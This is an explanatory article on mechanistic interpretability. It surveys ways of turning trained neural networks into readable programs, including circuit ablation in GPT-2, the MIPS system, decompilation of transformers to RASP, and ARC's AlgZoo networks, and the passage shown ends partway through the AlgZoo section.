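# Turning trained neural networks into readable algorithms: AI explainers and decomposition into parts

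## What it means to turn a trained network into a readable algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small arithmetic units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights. Developers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a large body of examples are good enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes people as specifying how models learn but not what they learn.

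Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what training produced inside a neural network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". An algorithm is a sequence of explicit steps, and the most exact way to write one down is as a computer program. The field's most ambitious goal is therefore to turn a network's trained numbers into a program that a person can read and that computes the same thing. Researchers have done this for some very small networks, but whether it can be done for a whole large model is disputed.

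### A network with two neurons

The smallest useful case has one input, two neurons and one output. A neuron is a single hidden unit: it multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Here that function is relu (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. One neuron multiplies the input x by 1, the other multiplies it by −1, and the output is their sum:

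`relu(x) + relu(-x)`

If x is 3, the neurons produce 3 and 0, and the output is 3. If x is −3, they produce 0 and 3, and the output is still 3. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The network computes the absolute value of x, which can be written in one line of Python: `return abs(x)`.

The example is artificial but plausible. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system that turns small trained networks into Python. They included tasks involving absolute values because they expected networks with relu neurons to learn them easily.

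### Why having every weight is not enough

Training rarely leaves weights as tidy as 1 and −1. Suppose the two input weights come out as 1.6 and −0.4, and the output layer multiplies the two activations by 0.625 and 2.5 before adding them. The network still computes absolute value exactly, because 0.625 × relu(1.6x) equals relu(x) and 2.5 × relu(−0.4x) equals relu(−x). Infinitely many other settings give the same function, but few people would recognise it from these four numbers. Michaud and colleagues had the same problem with their own networks, whose weights looked random after training. Many transformations of the weights leave a network's behaviour unchanged, and the random starting point of training effectively determines which version results.

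Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that people who study neural networks are in a strange position compared with other scientists. Unlike biologists, who have to work with imprecise instruments, they can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number at will, yet they may still not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that carries it out. For a neural network, we have essentially complete knowledge of the machinery but lack the algorithm.

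Testing from outside doesn't fill the gap, because a language model has too many possible inputs to try. The two-neuron network has one input, so anyone can graph it and see a V. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible forms. Olah (2022) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that programmers face the same problem, but can understand a program without checking its inputs one by one because the code is a compact description of what it does on all of them.

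### Source code that never existed

Programmers write source code, with named variables and comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary file of bare machine instructions. Working backwards from the binary is called decompilation, or more broadly reverse engineering. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared their work to the way a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Olah, a co-author, later matched the weights to the binary, the network's layout to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a variable to a neuron or a pattern across neurons.

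Olah takes two lessons from this. Nobody should expect a short answer, since taking apart a large program is hard and a large network is unlikely to be easier. But size alone doesn't make the task impossible, because compiled operating systems are also enormous and people do eventually work out how they function.

In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah raised an important difference between binaries and neural networks. A decompiler tries to recover source code that once existed, but training produces a network's weights directly, with nothing like source code in between. Interpretability researchers are therefore betting that something like source code can exist for a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this bet the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms behind a network's ability to handle new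 cases. They present it as a precondition for the whole project and do not claim to have proved it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and brevity

A rival explanation of the two-neuron network is `return x`. It matches the network on every input of zero or more, but on −3 it returns −3 while the network returns 3. Someone who tested it only with ages or prices would never find this mistake.

`return x` fails on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the same steps, meaning that the intermediate values in the explanation should closely match the activations at each layer. The program `return sqrt(x*x)` gives the right answer for every number, but the network never squares anything or takes a root.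 Even `return abs(x)` is incomplete by the stricter standard, because it doesn't show the split into two halves. The longer program `return max(x, 0) + max(-x, 0)` matches the network neuron by neuron. The difference doesn't matter for predicting outputs, but only the longer program helps predict what happens when someone edits one of the neurons.

Faithfulness also depends on which inputs are considered. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree and relative to a data distribution. If the inputs never included negative numbers, `return x` would always give the correct output.

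Completeness is the share of the network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. The explanation "For inputs of zero or more, the output is x" is correct but covers only half the number line. Most real explanations of language models cover a far smaller share. An account of how a model completes one kind of sentence can be correct and still leave out nearly everything the model does.

An explanation of a network has to be short as well as faithful and complete. Any network can be transcribed into Python by writing out every multiplication, and the transcript will be perfectly faithful and complete. For two neurons it is one readable line, but for a large language model it has billions of terms and is no easier to understand than the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for this reason, but they note that a zip file is also a compression and explains nothing.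 So an explanation has to be short in a way that helps a person understand the network.

These demands can conflict. A faithful account, for example, can be too large to follow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a similar list and says an explanation must meet all three demands: be faithful to the computation, legible to humans, and broad enough to hold across examples.

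### Why code is better than prose

"The network ignores the sign of its input" is a decent English description of the example, but it is vague, because it would also fit a network that returned twice the absolute value, or the square. The code `return abs(x)` specifies the output exactly, and anyone can run it and the network on a million inputs and count the disagreements.

A program can also replace the part of the network it explains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the ways to check an explanation, and cites researchers who replaced parts of an image network's curve detector with simple handmade versions. An English sentence cannot be used this way until a person or a model decides what it implies for each input.

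Sometimes we can also prove what a program does. For example, we can prove that the two-neuron network computes the absolute value of x. If x is zero or more, relu(x) is x and relu(−x) is 0, so the sum is x. If x is negative, relu(x) is 0 and relu(−x) is −x, so the sum is −x. These two cases cover every number, which no amount of testing could do.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build a programme for AI safety on this possibility. They argue that the advantage of neural networks lies in learning. Because a network's error changes smoothly with its weights, training can adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once trained, the network is just one way of running the algorithm it has learned, and ordinary software could run it too. They therefore propose to learn with networks,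 extract the result as code, prove that the code meets a specification, and run the code instead. They expect no loss of performance.

That expectation assumes the extraction works, and they concede that the insides of language models look far too messy for easy formal verification. Even when extraction works, a proof needs a precise statement of what the program should do, which is easy to write for absolute value and very hard to write for "be a safe assistant". The proof also applies to the original network only if the extracted program is equivalent to it. If it isn't, people have to run the program instead of the network.

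Code isn't automatically readable either. Olah's example is the line `y = x + 5`, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A useful decompiled network would need variable names that describe in words what each variable represents.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and keeps one such list for every position in the text. Elhage and colleagues call this running list the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after any layer is therefore a plain sum:

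stream = original token numbers + everything the attention heads have added + everything the MLP blocks have added

The contributions of a transformer's parts add up in the residual stream, so a researcher can examine them separately. A final set of weights converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and another list, called a key, for each token it can draw on. The better the query matches a token's key, the more the head copies from that token's position. It transforms what it copies and adds the result to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from and what it copies can be analyzed separately, because different weights determine each.

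MLP (for "multilayer perceptron") blocks contain the neurons and work on one position at a time. A block computes W₂ · relu(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at that position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The two-neuron network is a small MLP block, with W₁ = (1, −1), W₂ = (1, 1) and both constants zero. Elhage and colleagues note that a real block typically has four neurons for every number in the stream, and in large models the stream can have tens of thousands of numbers.

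### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

If the weights are instructions, a reader needs to know the variables they act on, which researchers call features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, and it grows stronger as the property does. In the two-neuron network, the features are "how far above zero" and "how far below zero", and each has its own neuron. Olah admits that a satisfying general definition is hard to find. For example, defining features as properties people can name would exclude anything a network represents that people have no concept for.

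Neurons and features often don't match one to one. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as pictures of cars and pictures of cats. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions, and found that such networks can store extra features this way when the features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

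The input of the two-neuron network roughly illustrates how this is possible. The single number x encodes both the distance above zero and the distance below zero, and the relu neurons can separate these two quantities because they never occur together. If both could occur at once, say 3 above and 3 below, they would cancel and the information would be lost. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. There is a separate dispute about how readable individual neurons are.

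### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one task inside a network. Researchers find which parts belong to a circuit by ablation, which means removing or blanking a part and seeing what changes. If they fix the second neuron of the example at zero, an input of 3 still gives 3, but −3 now gives 0, so that neuron matters only for negative inputs.

The result also depends on which value replaces the activation. Another method uses the activation's average. For inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, the second neuron's average is 2.5. Fixing the neuron at that value gives an output of 5.5 for an input of 3, so the neuron now seems to matter for positive inputs as well.

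Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied these ideas to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. In their task, a sentence mentions that Mary and John visited a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. They measured performance by how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one, which is 3.56 on average for the full model. With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average, the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of full performance. (They left the MLP blocks running throughout, so this is an explanation of the attention heads only.)

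A smaller, naive circuit came within 0.1 of this result, so matching outputs wasn't enough to tell the better explanation from the worse one. For example, suppose the absolute-value network had a spare copy of itself, and the output was the larger of the two results. An explanation covering only one copy would match every output, but it would wrongly imply that the network stops working when that copy is switched off.

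Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, of whether the circuit contains all the parts that the model uses for the task. They call this completeness, a narrower use of the word than the share of behaviour. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The naive circuit failed quickly. The 26-head circuit still behaved like the model when they removed heads at random or by type, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original score. The test is difficult partly because GPT-2 small has backup heads. When they blanked all the main name-copying heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They also tested for brevity, which they call minimality, and found that each of the 26 heads made at least a small difference.

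I read this as a fairly sobering result for its time.

### Two strategies

One strategy is to have another AI, an explainer model, examine the target model, or some part or record of it, and describe it in English or code. Tegmark and Omohundro first consider having a model write out its own knowledge as a program. They worry that AI might gain this skill only once it is as capable as people, since humans are the only species that does it at all well, and that this could be too late for safety purposes. They also consider giving a separate AI full access to the trained network. Using an explainer is appealing because there are so many weights to read, but it may confabulate, making a fluent but false claim. For example, an explainer that saw the two-neuron network run only on positive numbers could reasonably answer `return x`.

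The other strategy is decomposition, which means splitting the network into parts that people can understand separately, then putting them back together. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: breaking the network into simpler components, hypothesizing what each one does, and testing those hypotheses. The two-neuron network splits cleanly into its neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural parts of real networks. Much of the research effort goes into finding better ones. A poor choice of parts makes the later steps harder, because no short description will fit a part that does several unrelated jobs.

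In practice, researchers combine the two. Decomposing a large model can yield millions of parts, too many for people to label, so an AI model often writes the labels after looking at the inputs on which each part is most active. Researchers then score a label by whether a person or another model can use it to predict the part's activity on new text. This method has the same weakness as the tests that `return x` passed, because the result can depend on which inputs are chosen. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from.

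## Small networks rewritten as short programs

### Addition on a clock

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to zero when it reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A programmer would write this as `(a + b) % 113`. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they worked out by hand that it had learned a different algorithm, based on trigonometry.

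Pick a whole number k between 1 and 112 and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents an input a by the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), which mark a point on a circle. Adding a and b then means adding two angles, and two school identities do this using only products and sums:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it can compute from the same terms. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens for exactly one c, the correct answer. Subtracting 113 needs no separate step, because it changes the angle by a whole number of turns. A single value of k would leave very little margin, since some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for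 five values of k, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one value scores lower for others.

This formula fits on one line and covers all 12,769 pairs of inputs, which is about as good as an explanation of a network gets. But people had to find it themselves, and they did so for one network and one task. Michaud and colleagues observe that earlier work of this kind studied networks case by case and produced pseudocode at best.

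### From recurrent networks to Python

MIPS, a system built by Michaud and colleagues, rewrites trained networks as programs with no human involvement. It works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. One function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current item, and another computes the output from the hidden state.

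MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly. It then tidies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, which makes the extracted program much easier to read. When the task is to add the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without tidying has lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. After tidying, the program moves each number along by one place and returns `a+b+c+d+e`.

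The main difficulty is that hidden states are continuous, while programs about bits and integers need exact values. MIPS looks for clusters. In the network for adding two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight groups, which is what two bits would produce. Integers show up as evenly spaced points. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the states are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2 and the network is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once every state has an exact label, the two functions become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For binary addition it found:

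```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The variables c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carry and a is the output digit (`^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1). This is the standard addition method taught in schools, in base two. Michaud and colleagues then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to train a network, extract a program from it and prove the program correct has therefore worked for one tiny network, although the proof took manual effort.

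MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving meant producing a Python program with 100% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19. The comparison is indirect because GPT-4 never saw a network. It got two lists of ten numbers, an input and an output, and had three attempts to guess the rule. It could also draw on all the code in its training data, while MIPS had only what the network had learned. The 62 tasks exclude any that the recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on about half of the successfully trained networks.

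Some failures were near misses, where noise put a few wrong integers into a lookup table. Others were more basic, such as those on all three tasks of finding the most common number so far. The networks for these tasks kept a continuous quantity in their hidden state, but MIPS assumes a limited set of exact states. A method designed for transformers handles the same task in three lines.

### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

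A transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel, without a loop that updates a hidden state, and moves information between positions only through attention. Python is a poor fit for this, so in 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. A select operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "this position comes just before that one". An aggregate operation then averages a value over the marked positions. Together, these two operations represent an attention head. Element-wise operations act on each position separately and represent the MLP blocks.

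Researchers could already use a compiler, Tracr, to turn a RASP program into a transformer's weights, but recovering a program from the weights is harder. One approach is to train an AI decompiler on compiled programs, whose source is known. Another is to change the network, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) did in *Learning Transformer Programs*, where they designed and trained a modified transformer that is interpretable by construction. Neither approach covers transformers trained in the ordinary way, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompile small ones in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

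Their dialect, D-RASP, replaces the yes-or-no marks with scores, because real attention is a matter of degree. Every program starts with two variables. `token` records which token stands at each position, as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` records the position in the same way. There are four operations:

- `select(q=u, k=v, op=A)` gives each pair of positions a score. The score for looking from position i back to position s is u(i)ᵀ A v(s), where A is a table of numbers. When u and v are lists with a single 1, this just reads off one entry of the table.
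- `aggregate(s=α, v=w)` turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the softmax function (raise e to each score, then divide by the total), and takes the weighted average of w over the current and earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies any function to the variables at one position.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a table to get a score for each possible next token.

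### An exact translation

Decompilation first translates the transformer into a program without simplifying it. Huang and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, any GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program that gives exactly the same outputs, and they show how to calculate that program from the transformer's weights.

Take one attention head in the first layer. The residual stream that it reads is a sum of two parts at each position: numbers that depend on the token, and numbers that depend on the position. The head's score multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, so it has the form (token + position) × (token + position), which expands into four products, as in school algebra. Each becomes one selector:

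- current token with earlier token (for example, how strongly an "o" looks back at a "b")
- current token with earlier position
- current position with earlier token
- current position with earlier position (for example, how strongly position 7 looks back at position 6)

The table E converts tokens into stream numbers, P does the same for positions, and Q and K are the head's query and key weights. The four selector tables are then EᵀQᵀKE, EᵀQᵀKP, PᵀQᵀKE and PᵀQᵀKP. The program adds the four scores, applies softmax and uses the resulting weights in two aggregates, one averaging the tokens and one averaging the positions. Those two averages are enough to recover the head's original output exactly.

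Multiplying the weights together in this way makes them easier to read. The stream in such a model may be 256 numbers wide, and nobody knows what its 83rd number stands for. The product EᵀQᵀKE sums over those 256 numbers. For a model that works on the alphabet, the result is a table with a row and a column for each letter and a few special tokens. The width of the model therefore does not affect the length of the program. Earlier translations of transformers into logic wrote a formula for each number in the stream, so the formulas were as hard to interpret as the numbers.

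The assumption concerns layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the account of the residual stream as a plain sum left out. Before each part reads the stream, the network subtracts the average of the numbers and divides by their spread. The lists (3, −3) and (6, −6) both become (1, −1). Doubling the input no longer doubles the output, so a researcher can't split the stream into parts, follow each one separately and add up the results. Huang and colleagues replace the changing divisor with a fixed number, which makes the step linear, so the algebra above works. They cite evidence that language models can be retrained to tolerate this with little loss. For their own models, they train the fixed numbers to keep the outputs as close as possible to the original's, then check how much has changed. The proof is exact, but only for networks that still work after this substitution, and not all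 of them do.

### Why the exact program is enormous

There are more variables to track after the first layer. In a model with four heads per layer, `token` and `pos` each pass through four heads, which adds eight variables and brings the total to ten. In the version where Huang and colleagues split each MLP block into separate single-input functions, the block adds a processed version of each variable, which makes 20. Each second-layer head has to compare all 20 variables with all 20, so it needs 400 selectors, while a first-layer head needs four.

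Each variable stands for one route that information can take through the network, such as "the token, moved by the third head, then processed by the MLP block". The number of routes multiplies by ten with every layer, and the number of selectors by about a hundred. By the formula that Huang and colleagues give, the exact program has:

| Layers (four heads each) | Lines in the exact program |
|---|---|
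| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 16,201,616 |

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the same formula gives it more than 10^32 lines. This is a worse version of the perfect but useless transcript, because the translation is far longer than the list of weights it came from. But every line has a definite meaning in terms of tokens and positions, at least until the computation reaches an MLP block. Most of the work is then to find out how few of the lines matter.

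### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues prune the program in stages, so they never write out all sixteen million lines. They first treat each head and MLP block as a unit and remove connections between units, which deletes whole groups of related lines at once. They then expand only the remaining connections into separate routes, prune those routes, and prune individual selectors last.

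The pruning is a form of ablation. Every connection has a gate that can range from open to closed, and a training procedure adjusts all the gates together to close as many as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's. Closing a gate replaces the connection with a constant, which the procedure learns so as to do the least damage. The constant is the same at every position in the text, so the pruned program can run on inputs of any length. A circuit found in the usual way works only on sentences with the same layout, such as those with the name and the verb in fixed positions.

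The remaining program may be short but still full of learned tables. The next step tries to replace each table with a primitive from a small handmade library. The primitive `k==q` is a table with large numbers on its diagonal, which selects matching items. `k==q-1` selects the position just before the current one, and a table of zeros treats everything alike. The primitives for element-wise operations include one that does nothing and one that "hardens" a list by replacing its largest entry with 1 and all others with 0. The procedure tries the primitives in turn and accepts one if the program still agrees with the network closely enough.

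In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. For each of the rest, a reader has to work out what the operation does from a heat map of its table or a sample of inputs and outputs. A program with few lines can therefore still be hard to understand. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one refers to a table with more than 20,000 entries. A reader can sum up that table in a sentence because it has a visible pattern (the entries are largest where the second number is slightly bigger than the first), but the method doesn't guarantee such a pattern.

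Huang and colleagues test whether a program is faithful by running it and the network on random inputs and counting how often they agree. An input counts as a match only if the two make the same prediction at every position that training scored, so one wrong token in a long copied string makes the whole input a mismatch. They call the decompilation successful if some pruned program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, and they take the shortest such program. They say they chose this threshold by common sense. In two of the programs they print, the replacement with primitives then lowered agreement further, to 86% and 80%, though for both tasks a different network gave a program above 90%.

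### Finding the most frequent letter

The clearest result comes from models trained to name the most common letter in a string. The input is a start marker, some letters and a separator, and the model should then output the answer. After "o b r o" it should give "o". This is the full program that Huang and colleagues extracted, with some names changed to make it easier to read:

```
1. tally = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
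2. scores = project(inp=tally, op=(q==k), special_op=zeros)
3. answer = softmax(scores)
```

Line 1 averages the tokens seen so far. The empty brackets mean that pruning removed every selector, so all positions get equal weight. At the separator, the line averages six tokens: the start marker, the four letters and the separator itself. `tally` therefore holds 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 each for "b", "r" and the two markers.

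Line 2 of the program turns shares into scores. The primitive `q==k` passes each letter's share, multiplied by 10,000, to that same letter, so "o" scores about 3,333 and "b" and "r" about 1,667 each. The second part of the line gives the markers a score of zero whatever their share. Without it, a one-letter string would end in a tie between the letter, the start marker and the separator.

Line 3 converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax exaggerates differences, and with a gap this large practically all the probability goes to "o".

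Huang and colleagues got this program from a one-layer model, whose exact translation had 56 lines. They got an equivalent program from a four-layer model, whose translation had 16,201,616 lines. The first program agreed with its model 99% of the time, and the second 100%. The four-layer model has 16 heads and four MLP blocks, yet a single equal-weight average is enough to reproduce its behavior. They also trained ten copies of the one-layer model from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten copies led to the same program, because the program is the same whichever of the four heads does the averaging.

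Bakalova (2026), in a post with the same title as the paper, explains three more programs. The one for copying a string without repeated tokens uses two rounds of attention. In the first, each position records the preceding token. In the second, the model attends from the current token to the position whose recorded predecessor matches it, and copies the token there. If the string is "1 3 4 2" and the model has just written 3, it attends to the 4, whose predecessor was 3, and writes 4. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models. Here it was found by an automatic procedure that was not set up to look for it, although the library did include the two primitives the mechanism needs.

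Another program checks nested brackets up to a depth of four. It averages the tokens and passes the result to an element-wise operation. This operation allows a closing bracket only if opening brackets outnumber closing ones so far, and allows the string to end only if the two counts are equal.

### Which networks gave short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. A model that still works on the longer inputs generalises in length. The tasks were 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "strings of a's of even length". For each task, they kept the model that generalised best and some others for comparison.

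At least one model generalised on eight of the algorithmic tasks, and all the models that did could be decompiled. On the other three tasks (copying strings with repeated symbols, telling whether a string has an even number of 1s, and binary addition), no model generalised and none could be decompiled. For the formal languages, 14 models generalised, and nine of them could be decompiled. The three models that did not generalise could not be decompiled either.

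The failures look almost like the opposite of those of MIPS, which extracted correct programs for binary addition and for odd-or-even counting but not for finding the most common number. A recurrent network can track odd and even by flipping one bit at each step, which suits a method that looks for exact states, while a transformer averages over many positions at once, which suits a tally. How easily a network can be decompiled seems to depend partly on whether the task suits its architecture, since that affects whether training finds a neat solution.

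Size explains much less. One of the models that failed, for brackets nested up to three deep, has a single layer, a single head and a stream 16 numbers wide, while a much bigger four-layer model for depth 12 gave a readable program. (AlgZoo's 432-parameter model, which is outside this collection, has also not been fully explained.) The method worked for depths two, four and 12 but not for depth three, which suggests that the obstacle was how that one network turned out rather than the language. All five generalising models that failed did so because of layer normalisation, where replacing the divisor with a fixed number changed the outputs too much.

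### Short programs and longer inputs

Several researchers had conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. They tested this by writing a program for a task by hand, or showing that no short one exists, and then checking whether trained models generalised. Nobody had shown that the successful models contained such a program, and the models might instead have learned many special cases that happened to work on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues found short programs inside most of the models that generalise, which supports the conjecture much more directly. They also proved that a restricted form of D-RASP can define exactly the same functions as C-RASP, the dialect in which others had developed the theory.

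The result also helps judge when decompilation is possible. A program such as the letter tally applies the same rule at any length. A network that has memorised patterns for inputs of up to 50 tokens has no such rule, so there may be no short program to find. Huang and colleagues say nobody should expect to decompile these models, and regard the failure as a finding about the networks, not a defect of the method.

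The test itself may guarantee that models which fail on long inputs cannot be decompiled. The researchers measured agreement on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that breaks down after 50 gives erratic answers on the rest, which any program would have to reproduce to pass. To check this, they repeated the process using only short inputs on six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest ones. Three of the six then became decompilable. The change made no difference to the other three, whose agreement stayed close to zero once layer normalisation was linear. These three got almost every short input right by means that the method could not simplify. Testing on long inputs therefore explains about half of these failures, in a very small sample.

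Decompilation and generalisation are strongly associated, but the link is also inexact when Huang and colleagues retrain the same design from ten random starting points. On the task of copying a string whose adjacent pairs never repeat, all ten models generalised but only seven could be decompiled, so a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a network is messy. On a task that interleaves three separate majority votes, two models could be decompiled but none generalised, which shows that a decompiled network won't necessarily generalise.

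An extracted program might give the same answers as a network without being the algorithm the network runs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six different RASP programs that all check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first and others look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva built 100 transformers from each program, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate, so a reader could hardly tell from the answers alone which algorithm was running. D-RASP programs are stronger evidence of a network's algorithm, because each line comes from specific parts of the network and its own weights. They are also fairly stable. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run that passed the 90% test gave the same program.

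Still, the match test shows only that the surviving parts are *sufficient*, not that the removed parts do nothing, a limitation that the backup heads in GPT-2 small exposed. A network can also change its algorithm while its answers stay the same. In the model that copies strings with unique pairs, a version saved at step 3,300 of training ran two separate matching operations and added the results. The final version performed no better, but it combined three neighbouring tokens into one large joint variable inside an MLP block, which is harder to read.

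### What confines the method to small models

Some of the restrictions are probably temporary. The method applies to models that add a learned set of numbers for each position to the stream, as GPT-2 does, but most recent language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues chose the older design because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for it.

Vocabulary size is a more serious problem. The tables have one row per token, and they are readable because the tasks here use at most about 150 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single token-to-token table would have 2.5 billion entries, and a joint variable over three tokens, like the one in the copying model, would have more than 10^14 places. A person could understand such a table only if it followed a simple pattern or someone first grouped the tokens into meaningful classes, which the method doesn't do.

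The biggest restriction is that every model here learned one task with a crisp rule. A language model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else from the same text, and Huang and colleagues say in their conference slides that such a model as a whole likely cannot be decompiled into a short RASP program. This seems right, and better pruning would not change it, because a short program cannot hold all those facts. They think language models may contain short subprograms for particular jobs, and the induction heads found in them are some evidence for this. Huang and colleagues leave extracting these subprograms to future work, which would have to isolate each one from everything else the model does with the same heads and residual stream.

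## A 432-parameter network that resisted full explanation

Huang and colleagues accepted a program as a decompilation if it agreed with the network on 90% of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, has a much stricter standard, by which even tiny networks are hard to explain. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which in the networks discussed here are all weights. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC has not managed to explain it.

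The post introducing ARC's *AlgZoo* collection argues that researchers who hope for complete explanations have spent too much effort partly understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. Before anyone can understand a model with billions of parameters, understanding one with a few hundred should probably become easy.

### The task and the equations

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.3, 1.9, −0.5, 1.2, the answer is the fourth position. The network is recurrent, like those that MIPS works on, and its hidden state has d neurons. For a list of n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, it computes:

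```
h_0     = 0
h_(t+1) = relu(W_hh · h_t + W_hi · x_t)
scores  = W_oh · h_n
```

W_hi holds the d weights that feed in each new number, W_hh the d × d weights that connect the neurons to one another, and W_oh the n × d weights that turn the final state into one score per position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The total is d + d² + nd weights, which comes to 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

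### Ten parameters, fully explained

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC built a ten-parameter network by hand that always finds it:

```
W_hi = (+1, -1)
W_hh = (-1 +1)      W_oh = (+1 -1)
       (+1 -1)             (-1 +1)
```

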